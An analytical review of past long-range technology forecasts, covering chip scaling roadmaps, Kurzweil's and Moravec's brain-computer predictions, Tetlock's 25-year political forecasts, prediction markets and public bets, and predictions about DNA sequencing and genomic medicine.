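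Dennard scaling, the rule that transistors can shrink without producing more heat per square millimetre, depends on lowering the voltage, which became impossible when transistor lengths fell below about 90 nanometres. A transistor that runs at a lower supply voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage, and then it doesn't switch off completely. Current leaks through it even when it is idle, and the leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the switching voltage. If the supply voltage stays fixed while the clock speed keeps rising, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory notes that Intel cancelled its planned Tejas processor because it used too much power.

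In Kahng's tables, the 2001 roadmap assumed that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, even as leakage rose a thousandfold. In practice the voltage stayed near 1 volt. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches depends on the square of the voltage, so it was about six times what the roadmap had allowed for.

Transistors can still shrink when the voltage stays fixed. If the clock speed stays fixed too, heat per square millimetre rises by only about 40% per generation, and designers can offset that by using simpler circuits and switching off idle ones. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and an Intel server chip had 7.2 billion in 2016. The count doubled about every two years, although part of the increase came from making the chip larger.

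Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or *cores*, on each chip. A single core's performance had improved by 52% a year from 1986 until about 2002, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but by 2006 a core was nearly three times slower than that trend implied. More cores can't fully replace a faster one, because only some work can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

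### Kurzweil's and Moravec's brain-level computers

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast is that a cheap computer would match the human brain by about 2019. Secondary accounts disagree about the details. In 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gave the price as $1,000, the date as 2020 to 2025, and the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations per second. Kurzweil's own figure for the brain was 20 million billion, a million times higher, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second.

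The book gives two prices for a computer with the brain's capacity in 2019. The chapter on that year describes "a $4,000 computing device (in 1999 dollars)", while the timeline at the back lists $1,000. The higher price fits Kurzweil's own arithmetic. He wrote that $2,000 of specialised chips could do 2 billion connection calculations per second in 1997, and that this speed would double every year. Twenty-two doublings give about 8 million billion calculations per second for $2,000 in 2019, or 17 million billion for $4,000.

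In 1999, $4,000 was worth about $6,100 in 2019 dollars, enough to buy four of Nvidia's best gaming cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, and a basic computer to hold them. The table gives the cards' combined peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. It also compares that speed with a much lower estimate of the brain's speed by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Type of arithmetic | Four cards, operations per second | Share of Kurzweil's brain (20,000 trillion) | Share of Moravec's brain (100 trillion) |
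|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 54 trillion | 0.3% | 54% |
| 16-bit, in special units for neural networks | 430 trillion | 2% | 430% |
| 4-bit, in the same units | 1,720 trillion | 9% | 1,720% |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 therefore failed by a factor of 12 to 370, depending on the method of counting. A good graphics card had met his forecast for 2009, a trillion calculations per second for $1,000. But reaching his 2019 figure required computing power per dollar to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, faster than doubling every year. In early 2025, the same budget, adjusted for inflation, would have bought three of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards at list price. Their combined advertised 4-bit speed is about half of Kurzweil's target, so his timing error is at least +6 years even on the most generous count.

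In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye. He judged that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work, and roughly 100 trillion to match the whole brain, which is about 75,000 times larger. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. An RTX 5090 graphics card, which had a list price of $1,999 in 2025, does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so he was right if those operations count as instructions. If only instructions on an ordinary processor count, cheap machines were still several hundred times too slow.

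In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. A $699 gaming graphics card passed that speed in 2017, about 13 years earlier than he predicted.

Moravec succeeded and Kurzweil failed more because of their estimates of the brain's computing power than because of their skill in extending trends. The estimates differ 200-fold, which is between seven and eight doublings. This difference moves the forecast date by less than eight years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, and by 19 years if it doubles every two and a half years. Neither hardware forecast settles whether a machine with enough computing power would think.

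### Did the engineers see it coming?

Luu, who was following the roadmaps at the time, argues that anyone who talked to chip engineers would have known that easy speed gains were ending. By his account, the expectation was so common that undergraduate classes discussed it. He says Kurzweil looked only at the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's claim that progress was speeding up also relied heavily on a single data point from before silicon chips and on a few years when companies were racing to beat the roadmap.

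There is good evidence that some engineers expected the slowdown. In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, modelled how processors would perform as they shrank. They found that conventional designs could improve by at most 12.5% a year, compared with the 50–60% that buyers were used to. This was somewhat too pessimistic for the next decade, when single cores improved by about 20% a year, but it was much closer than the roadmap. They were only partly right about the cause. They stressed that signals would take too long to travel along thin wires, but it was mostly heat that stopped clock speeds from rising.

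The roadmap's own designers had found another limit. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the number in sequence between clock ticks by a factor of 1.4. Kahng explains that there is a minimum amount of useful work per tick, so designers had little room left to cut that number further. He writes in his slides that clock speed will no longer double with each generation. The tables in the same slides still show it rising 17-fold in 15 years, so the group expected growth to slow but not to stop.

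So the industry's official forecast made poor use of the available knowledge of the mechanisms. The Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson later called the belief in ever-faster chips "faith-based science" and included himself among the believers, according to *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe*. A critic who quotes only the engineers who gave warnings is choosing them with hindsight, much as Luu did when he picked his successful insiders from memory.

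Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that Moore's law would end by 2020 and that some other technology would then take over. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described the shrinking of components as the fifth "paradigm" to carry exponential growth.

Graphics processors are the best evidence for his view. A game must calculate the colour of millions of points on the screen, and can do most of them at the same time, so graphics chips have thousands of simple cores instead of a few fast ones. The RTX 2080 Ti has 4,352 cores, each running at about 1.5 GHz, which is slower than a desktop processor of 2001. Neural networks also consist mostly of many small calculations that can run at the same time. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was trained on two gaming cards.

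This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth would continue by another route, but not the routes or the speed he expected. His candidates in 1999 included stacked chips, carbon nanotubes, light and DNA, whereas graphics processors are flat silicon chips that depend on the same shrinking transistors as before. In the 2009 interview, he predicted another billionfold rise in computing power per dollar over 25 years, which means doubling every ten months. At that rate, the gain by early 2025 would have been several hundred thousandfold. The actual gain for graphics cards was a few tens of times in 32-bit arithmetic, and perhaps a thousandfold if one compares the 32-bit speed of old cards with the 4-bit speed of new ones. Much of the growth in the computing used for recent AI came from buying more chips.

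The engineers who explained the slowdown also noticed this route early. Three years before the 2012 contest, an article from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described an Nvidia graphics chip with 128 fairly general cores as a sign of where mainstream computing was heading.

But their next forecast was only half right. In slides on the website of the computing association USENIX, Patterson announced a "new Moore's Law" under which the number of cores would double with each generation while the clock speed stayed about the same. The number of cores on graphics chips grew at roughly that rate, from 128 in 2006 to 4,352 in 2018. But Intel's main desktop line had four cores in 2007 and still had four in 2016, when doubling every two years would have given about 90. Manufacturers could have built desktop chips with many more cores, as they did for servers, but most desktop programs could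 not have used them.

### From faster chips to things people use

Several of the predictions described earlier failed even though the trends behind them continued. The table sorts some of the clearer cases by where they went wrong.

| Forecast | Did the trend continue? | Did the product arrive? | Did people adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 roadmap: 19 GHz processors by 2013 | No | No | – |
| Kurzweil: a brain-level computer for $4,000 in 2019 | Too slowly | No | – |
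| Kurzweil: comfortable virtual reality at the price of a game by 2007 | Yes | About nine years late | A small minority |
| Kurzweil: most text dictated by 2009 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Kurzweil: most meetings remote in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Only during the pandemic |
| Dixon: several phone numbers per household by 2005 | Yes | Yes | Not as extra home lines |

Virtual reality shows how a forecaster can overlook what else a product needs. Kurzweil wrote that "yet faster computers" would remove the delay in drawing each scene and sharpen the picture, making good headsets comfortable and affordable by 2007. Computers did get fast enough, but a headset also needs small, sharp, cheap screens and accurate head tracking. These became affordable largely because smartphone makers bought similar screens and sensors in huge numbers. The first widely sold headsets for computers and game consoles came out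 in 2016.

Dictation software that could type continuous speech was on sale in 1997, and by the late 2010s it was accurate enough for most purposes. People kept using keyboards anyway because typing is quieter, more private in an office and easier to correct mid-sentence.

Nobody has back-tested forecasts of product arrival or adoption the way Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of cost. They could test 6,391 forecasts because someone had recorded each technology's price year after year. There is no comparable record of how long it takes, once a technology reaches a given price, for a given product to appear or for people to adopt it. A forecaster who extrapolates the price of memory 20 years ahead can expect to be wrong by up to about a decade. A forecast of what people will do with that memory is also subject to error in predicting products and their adoption, which nobody has measured.

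## Long-range forecasts that carried probabilities or bets

A few forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s came with probabilities, market prices or bets, which can be tested in different ways. If someone gives probabilities for many events, a grader can measure both calibration and discrimination. A market price can be treated as a group's probability, so a grader can check prices in the same way once enough questions have settled. A bet reveals much less about the bettor's confidence, because someone who takes an even-money bet presumably expects to win but may be 55% or 99% sure.

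### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

The best evidence comes from Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock's study of political experts. Most of its forecasts looked one to five years ahead, but he also asked two small groups about the next 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

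Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, which required at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would break up or a border would move. Fifteen of the 47 counted as experts on nuclear weapons because they had worked or written on the subject, and nine counted as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

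The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of 10%, and Tetlock told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better, alongside two baselines. One assigns every event a 0% chance, and the other assigns every event the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

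| Questions | Experts | Non-experts | Always 0% | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts were very good at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, a country that went nuclear within 25 years had a 97% chance of getting a higher probability from the experts than a country that didn't. For the generalists, the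 figure was 89%.

Expertise didn't improve predictions of border changes. In 25-year forecasts, border experts gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 41% and 14%.

The forecasts were well calibrated on both subjects, with stated probabilities typically about five percentage points from the actual frequencies. But most answers were a probability of zero and most of those were right, which makes good calibration fairly easy. Forecasts above 50% are a harder test. The nuclear experts made 66 of them and were right 77% of the time, while the non-experts were right only 55% of the time. Border experts were right in 76% of such forecasts, but in most of their forecasts about changes that did happen (96 of 162), they gave a probability below 50%.

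The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and most of them count several times because Tetlock asked about them in both years and at three horizons. The paper's significance tests treat these as separate cases, which makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Still, the published averages imply that about half of that advantage at 25 years came from giving lower probabilities to countries that never went nuclear. The advantage also remained when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb.

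They also ran a check that doesn't depend on how the forecasts turned out. If a risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people whose first figure was 10% or more raised their later figures by less than a constant risk would imply, though the nuclear experts came closest to matching it. A real risk can rise or fall over time, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. Readers can apply the same arithmetic to any forecaster who gives probabilities for several dates.

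### Do experts fall to chance after five years?

In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts "declined toward chance five years out". This is easy to misread as "declined *to* chance", and people often cite Tetlock for the claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

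The notes to his article on Open Philanthropy's website include the scores and a way to convert them into more familiar units. "Short" here means one or two years, and "long" usually means three to five.

| Forecasters | Typical calibration gap, short | Typical calibration gap, long | Variation in outcomes predicted, short | Variation in outcomes predicted, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15 points | 16 points | 16% | 13% |
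| Non-experts | 15 points | 14 points | 14% | 13% |

At the shorter horizon, the experts did not do much better than random guessing, which would predict none of the variation. At the longer horizon, they kept about four-fifths of their discrimination but lost their small lead over the non-experts.

The 2005 book contains only a few 10-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, so it can't show how accurate long-range forecasts are. The later results for 10-year and 25-year forecasts rule out the strong version of the claim, at least for the questions Tetlock picked.

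### From politics to technology

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted slow changes, ones that occur in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes the good scores partly to easy questions and partly to unusually talented forecasters.

The nuclear questions were about the spread of the bomb, a technology that had existed since 1945. The forecasters had to judge which governments wanted one, could build one and would risk the consequences. That is more like predicting which companies will adopt an existing machine than predicting when someone will invent a new one.

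Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders. If so, experts should have a larger advantage on technologies where they know which steps remain, such as the next generation of memory chips, than on those where nobody knows what is missing. This explanation is plausible, but the study compared only two subjects, which is too few to test it.

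The baselines also differ. In politics, a forecast of no change is hard to beat over short periods, and at five years it did as well as the nuclear experts. It would have been a terrible forecast for the price of computing. So the study is good evidence that people can have some foresight at 25 years, but we can't infer from its scores how accurate a 25-year technology forecast is likely to be.

### The Foresight Exchange

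Technology was a common subject on the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that opened on the web in the mid-1990s under the name Idea Futures. Players could write their own claims and trade on them. A contract paid one unit if the claim came true and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.2 meant roughly a 20% chance.

*The Power of Play* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2000) compared past prices with outcomes and found that the prices were well calibrated. For example, about one in five of the claims priced at around 0.2 came true. The result was surprising at the time because many economists doubted that people would trade carefully with no money at stake. *Science* published a short version of the paper in February 2001.

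But the market was only about six years old, so none of its settled claims had been priced more than about six years before they settled. Waiting only partly solves this problem, because a claim that something will exist by 2025 can usually settle early only by coming true. The long-dated claims that settle first are therefore mostly true, and anyone who grades the market too soon will conclude that its prices were too low.

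The press release for the study, NEC Research Institute's *The power of play* (2001), listed three current prices, and all three dates have now passed:

| Claim | Price in early 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists confirm the Higgs boson by 2005 | 77% | No: they found it in 2012 |
| A cure for HIV by 2005 | 14% | No |
| A moon base by 2025 | 50% | No |

The average Brier score for these prices is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% every time. Three examples from a press release are far too few to judge a market by. Someone with the exchange's price records could now run the same test on its 10-year and 20-year claims, but no one seems to have published the results of such a test.

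The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation unconnected with the exchange, ran a small real-money market for its supporters. One question was when someone would win its Feynman Grand Prize, which requires a working robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and a simple calculating device half that size. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports that, after the 1999 meeting, traders put the odds of an award by 2020 at 60–65%. Nobody has won the prize. The odds reflected only the opinions of people who cared enough about nanotechnology to support the institute.

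The market was also very thin, and the 2000 gathering added only $1,300 to it. Foresight Institute reported odds of 20–60% for one new claim, that someone would copy a human brain into a computer before 2030. The lower number was the most anyone had offered to pay for the contract, and the higher was the least anyone would accept. That gap was too wide to give a usable probability.

### Why markets price distant events badly

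Even in a busy market, prices are less reliable for distant events because traders have to tie up their money until the question settles. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) worked out how this distorts prices.

Suppose a contract costs $p$ and pays $1 if the event happens. Let $b$ be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by then. A trader who thinks the event has probability $q$ should buy only if

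$$q > pb,$$

and should bet against it only if

$$1-q > (1-p)b.$$

Everyone whose belief falls between these limits stays out of the market.

If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, $b$ is about 1.63 after ten years. A buyer who is certain the event will happen should pay no more than 61 cents, because 61 cents invested elsewhere would also grow to a dollar. Similarly, someone who is certain it won't happen should refuse to bet against it at any price below 39 cents. So every trade in a ten-year market should take place between 39 and 61 cents, whatever people believe. After a little over 14 years, $b$ passes 2, and no price is worthwhile for both sides.

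Page and Clemen tested the idea on 1,787 markets and more than 500,000 trades from the betting site Intrade. Events priced at 20% happened about 15% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened about 87% of the time. In political markets the figures were 11% and 93%. As their model predicts, the bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. But prices very close to 0% or 100% were about right, which the model doesn't explain. Page and Clemen suggest that some people trading at those prices were betting for fun.

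The longest of these markets lasted 649 days, so the study doesn't measure the distortion over longer periods. Play money doesn't remove the distortion. Players on the Foresight Exchange gave up no bank interest, but they couldn't use play money locked in a claim about 2025 to profit from claims that settled sooner. The 50% price for a moon base may therefore have been much higher than the average player's estimate. A market can reduce the distortion by paying interest on the stakes.

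Forecasting sites that simply ask for probabilities avoid the problem. PredictionBook, where people recorded their own predictions, opened in 2008, and Metaculus opened in 2015. No published calibration study of either site seems to cover only forecasts made five or more years ahead. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes how Metaculus later asked 20 professional forecasters and the public about trends over the next century, but most of their answers can't be checked for decades.

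### Long Bets

The Long Now Foundation opened Long Bets in 2002 as a public register of wagers that run for at least two years. The winnings go to charity. The first bet on the register, between Kurzweil and Kapor, is still open.

Relatively few of the settled bets concern computing or biotechnology, though no one seems to have published a count by subject. The table gives four well-known examples of computing and web bets whose deadlines have passed.

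| Prediction | Predictor and challenger | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs will rank above *The New York Times* in Google searches on the top five news stories of 2007 | Dave Winer, Martin Nisenholtz | Yes |
| By 2010, shops will print more than half of all books on demand for the customer | Jason Epstein, Vint Cerf | No |
| By 2012, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* will have called Russia the world leader in software development | Esther Dyson, Bill Campbell | No |
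| The web address of this bet, made in 2011, will no longer work in 2022 | Jeremy Keith, Matt Haughey | No |

The challengers won three of the four bets, but we can infer little from this about bettors in general. Every settled bet has one winner and one loser, so bettors as a group always win half the time. A full count of settled bets could show whether people who predict a change win less often than those who bet against it, but it would cover only predictions that somebody thought were worth challenging.

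The best-known bet on biotechnology proved hard to settle. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against it. Rees would win if the covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory, but in 2021 the two men agreed that nobody yet knew whether it had.

Another bettor predicted that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth by 2018. The challenger took no financial risk, because nobody would have been alive to collect if the prediction had come true.

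### Caplan's perfect record

Bryan Caplan, whom Luu included among his good forecasters, had won all 23 of his settled public bets by the early 2020s. Caplan chose his bets, usually against someone who expected a dramatic change. If the bets were independent and he had a 95% chance of winning each one, he would win all 23 about 31% of the time, compared with about 1 time in 8 million if each bet were a coin flip.

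His record is good evidence that he can recognise an exaggerated claim, and that people who make such claims are often willing to bet on them at poor odds. It is weak evidence about how often large changes happen. Even with 23 wins in a row, his chance of losing each bet could have been as high as 12%. The record also doesn't show whether he can tell which changes will happen, because someone who bet against every predicted large change without thinking would do just as well until one happened.

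One of Caplan's wins shows that a forecast can be correct and still mislead people who rely on it. In 2008 he bet that no European Union member with more than 10 million people would leave before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on January 31, 2020, so Caplan won by a month. The bet counts as much as his other 22 wins, but it would have badly misled a company that relied on his forecast when choosing where to build a factory.

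Tetlock's forecasters had the same advantage on one question. In 1997 the nuclear experts estimated, on average, an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts estimated 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better, but a single outcome can't show which group was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts.

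This approach worked less well for Caplan when he bet on AI. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams. He then bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had been crying wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Betting against them would have won nearly every time during those decades, but a bettor could not have told from that record when to stop.

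## Predictions about biotechnology and lifespan

DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters, or *bases*, in DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. Around 2000, many scientists expected sequencing to get cheaper and transform medicine soon afterwards. It became cheap sooner than most expected, but much of the expected medical progress came late or still hasn't happened.

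### Reading and writing DNA

Rob Carlson, a physicist who studies the biotechnology industry, began measuring its progress in 2000. So few figures had been published that he phoned laboratories for them, he recalls in *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022). His 2003 paper charted how many DNA bases one person could read or write in a day and compared the growth with Moore's law. One reviewer objected that they knew of no data showing exponential progress in sequencing, which was reasonable because Carlson's paper was the first to collect any.

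Other people soon treated the charts as forecasts. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, Carlson (2005) wrote that he had not meant them as a quantitative prediction, but he guessed that they gave a lower bound on future progress. He expected biology to change faster than chipmaking because biology is cheap, whereas chipmakers have to plan and finance factories that cost billions.

His later figures make it possible to test that guess. The third column extends the growth rate in the second.

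| Bases per person per day | Early figures | Trend extended | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 25,600 in 1986, 576,000 in 1999 | 8 million in 2010 | 17 billion in 2010 |
| Writing | 200 in 1990, 138,000 in 2000 | 13 million in 2007 | 2.5 million in 2007 |

DNA reading exceeded the trend by a factor of about 2,000, or about 200 if one extends only the faster growth of 1994–1999. DNA writing fell short by a factor of five. Carlson's lower bound held only for reading, although he had expected both to speed up for the same reason.

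Carlson attributes this to limited demand. A better chip needs more transistors, but a company that has designed a useful gene needs only one copy of it, because living cells can make the rest. Prices fell about as fast as orders grew, so the industry's revenue hardly rose in ten years and many DNA-writing companies went bankrupt. For a decade after 2011, nobody sold new machines for writing DNA. The price of a made-to-order gene still fell from $4 per base in 2003 to 2 cents in 2017, but the price of short pieces of DNA fell only from 15 cents per base to 5.

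### The thousand-dollar genome

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The table gives some of the figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Month | Cost of one human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| November 2019 | $989 |
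| May 2022 | $562 |

Extending the 2001–2007 trend puts the cost of sequencing a genome at about $1.2 million in January 2012, 150 times the actual cost. The cost fell faster than that trend because the sequencing centres switched in 2008 to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. After 2012, the cost halved only about every 2.7 years, which is slower than Moore's law. Extending the 2007–2012 trend would have predicted a cost of less than a tenth of a cent per genome by 2022.

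Francis Collins, who ran the institute from 1993 to 2008, forecast the $1,000 genome at least twice. Around 2001 he expected it by 2030, according to a 2021 retrospective in GEN, a biotechnology magazine. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he expected it within three to five years. The sequencing company Illumina announced in 2014 that it had reached this price, but the institute's average first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. The earlier forecast was too pessimistic by 16 years if judged by Illumina's announcement, or by 11 years if judged by the institute's average. The later forecast was right by the first measure and at least four years too optimistic by the second.

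Illumina based its price on a customer who bought ten machines and kept them busy. The institute's figure is also partly theoretical. For most of the period, its centres were not sequencing whole human genomes to the standard used for the figure, so staff calculated it from the cost of sequencing a million bases. They included labour, chemicals, machines and overheads, but not the cost of assembling and interpreting the sequence, work that is also needed to find the cause of a patient's disease.

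### Collins's predictions for 2010 and 2020

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) imagined a doctor's visit in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. He learns that his risk is 2.5 times the average for heart disease, 4 times for colon cancer and 6 times for lung cancer. His doctor uses his genes to choose drugs that bring his heart risk down to normal, and he quits smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

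Collins made more predictions in a 2001 journal article with the geneticist Victor McKusick, which they later adapted as *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian). In 2010 he revisited an old slide with six predictions for that year, and wrote that it was fair to say all six had come true, "with some caveats". The table lists those six, then one that GEN attributes to him and three from the article with McKusick. The verdicts are based on Collins's review and GEN's interviews with specialists.

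| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests exist for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Right |
| Doctors can reduce the risk for several of them | 2010 | Right |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Right for Collins, but many doctors were still uneasy with genetic results in 2021 |
| Genetic testing of embryos is widely available and fiercely debated | 2010 | Right |
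| The United States bans genetic discrimination | 2010 | Right: a 2008 law covers jobs and health insurance |
| Access to genetic medicine remains unequal | 2010 | Right |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | Late by the date of US approvals |
| Doctors routinely use genes to predict the response to many drugs | 2020 | Mostly wrong: testing before prescribing was still relatively rare |
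| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Depends on "gene-based" |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint and a matching therapy | 2020 | Partly right: common for some cancers, far from universal |

Collins got a perfect score on the slide mostly because his predictions were easy to fulfill. Access was already unequal in 2000, and a test can "be available" without being much use. In the same article, he called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and conceded that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's health care, which a grader would miss by looking only at the six predictions.

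Like some of Kurzweil's forecasts, Collins's forecast of gene-based drugs is hard to judge because its terms are ambiguous. In his 1999 lecture, he counted genetically engineered insulin, on sale since 1982, as a gene-based drug. By that definition, gene-based drugs for diabetes already existed. If he meant drugs that came out of the genome project, there were almost none for hypertension or mental illness by 2020.

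Collins's prediction about John's visit was less accurate. *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010) describes a test of 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. The variants did not help predict which of 19,000 women became ill over 12 years, and asking about family history worked better. In 2018 another team combined millions of variants into a score that identified 8% of people as having at least three times the usual risk. A result like John's 2.5-fold risk therefore became plausible about eight years later than predicted, and it took millions of variants instead of the two genes Collins named.

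Evans, Meslin and colleagues (2011), in *Deflating the genomic bubble*, doubted that even a good risk score would do what Collins expected. Most people are at substantial risk of heart disease, so a good diet helps them whatever their genes. For a rare disease, moving someone's lifetime risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 rarely changes what a doctor would do. They also found little evidence that people make lasting changes to their diet or exercise after learning of a genetic risk. If such news did change behaviour, it could also do harm. For everyone with a raised risk there is someone with a lowered one, and a smoker who got a better result than John's on the same test might decide to keep smoking.

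The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US Centers for Disease Control, had raised a related problem much earlier. In a reply to the 1999 lecture, it called the scenario optimistic and warned that there was little investment in the studies the scenario would need. Collins had excellent inside information about sequencing, but his forecast also depended on how well genes predict illness and how patients respond, which other people understood better.

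Collins also had a reason to be optimistic, since his institute depended on money from Congress. Evans and colleagues list funding, jobs and fame among the things that tempt researchers to oversell. Eric Green, who succeeded Collins at the institute, told GEN that bold predictions are a useful source of inspiration. They may be, but a forecast meant to inspire is less useful as an estimate.

In 2000 Collins expected the larger transformation in perhaps "another 15 or 20 years", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*. In 2010 he said that most of the revolution would come in the next 10 to 20 years, according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*. His forecast had slipped from 2015–2020 to 2020–2030 in a decade, much like the Japanese panels' forecasts for stopping the spread of cancer.

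### From a gene to a medicine

Cheap sequencing speeds up only the steps that need sequencing. Suppose a medicine takes 15 years to reach patients, and finding the right gene takes three of them. If sequencing became free and instantaneous, the medicine would still take 12 years.

Collins's own work is a good example. In 1989, his laboratory and several others found the gene for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, after years of searching that cost about $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could do the same in a few days. But treatments took far longer. His 1999 lecture mentioned sodium phenylbutyrate, a drug then in trials for the disease, but it never became a standard treatment. US regulators approved the first drug to correct the underlying fault in 2012, for a mutation that about 4% of patients have. In 2019 they approved a combination that suits about 90%.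 Most patients therefore waited 30 years after the gene was found for a drug that corrects the fault, even though a single gene causes the disease.

Common diseases are much more complicated. Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to affect the risk of diabetes. Geneticists have since linked several hundred regions of the genome to diabetes, most with tiny effects. A drug that acts on one of these will usually do little for the disease as a whole.

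The forecasters' example of the new medicine was STI-571, now called imatinib, which treats a form of leukaemia. One abnormal gene drives that cancer, and the drug blocks the protein that gene makes. The first patient took it in 1998, and US regulators approved it in May 2001. This success was misleading because few drugs work well enough to get through trials and regulation that quickly. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and proving a small benefit in a slowly progressing disease takes thousands of patients and several years.

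Gene therapy, which adds a working gene to a patient's cells, also had serious safety problems. A teenage volunteer died in a trial in 1999, and several children in later trials developed leukaemia. GEN dates the first two US approvals to 2017 and 2019, and the first of these gives a timing error of +7 years. Europe had approved a gene therapy in 2012, which reduces the error to +2 years. A lenient grader could even count the forecast as correct, because by 2010 experimental gene therapy had already given some children a working immune system.

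In late 2023, British and then US regulators approved Casgevy, the first medicine to use gene editing, which changes a patient's existing DNA. It treats sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Collins had expected "successful gene therapy" by 2010, 13 years earlier. GEN points out that his predictions did not mention gene editing, and CRISPR, the technique behind Casgevy, dates from 2012. It is therefore fairer to call Casgevy a development he did not foresee than a prediction that came true late.

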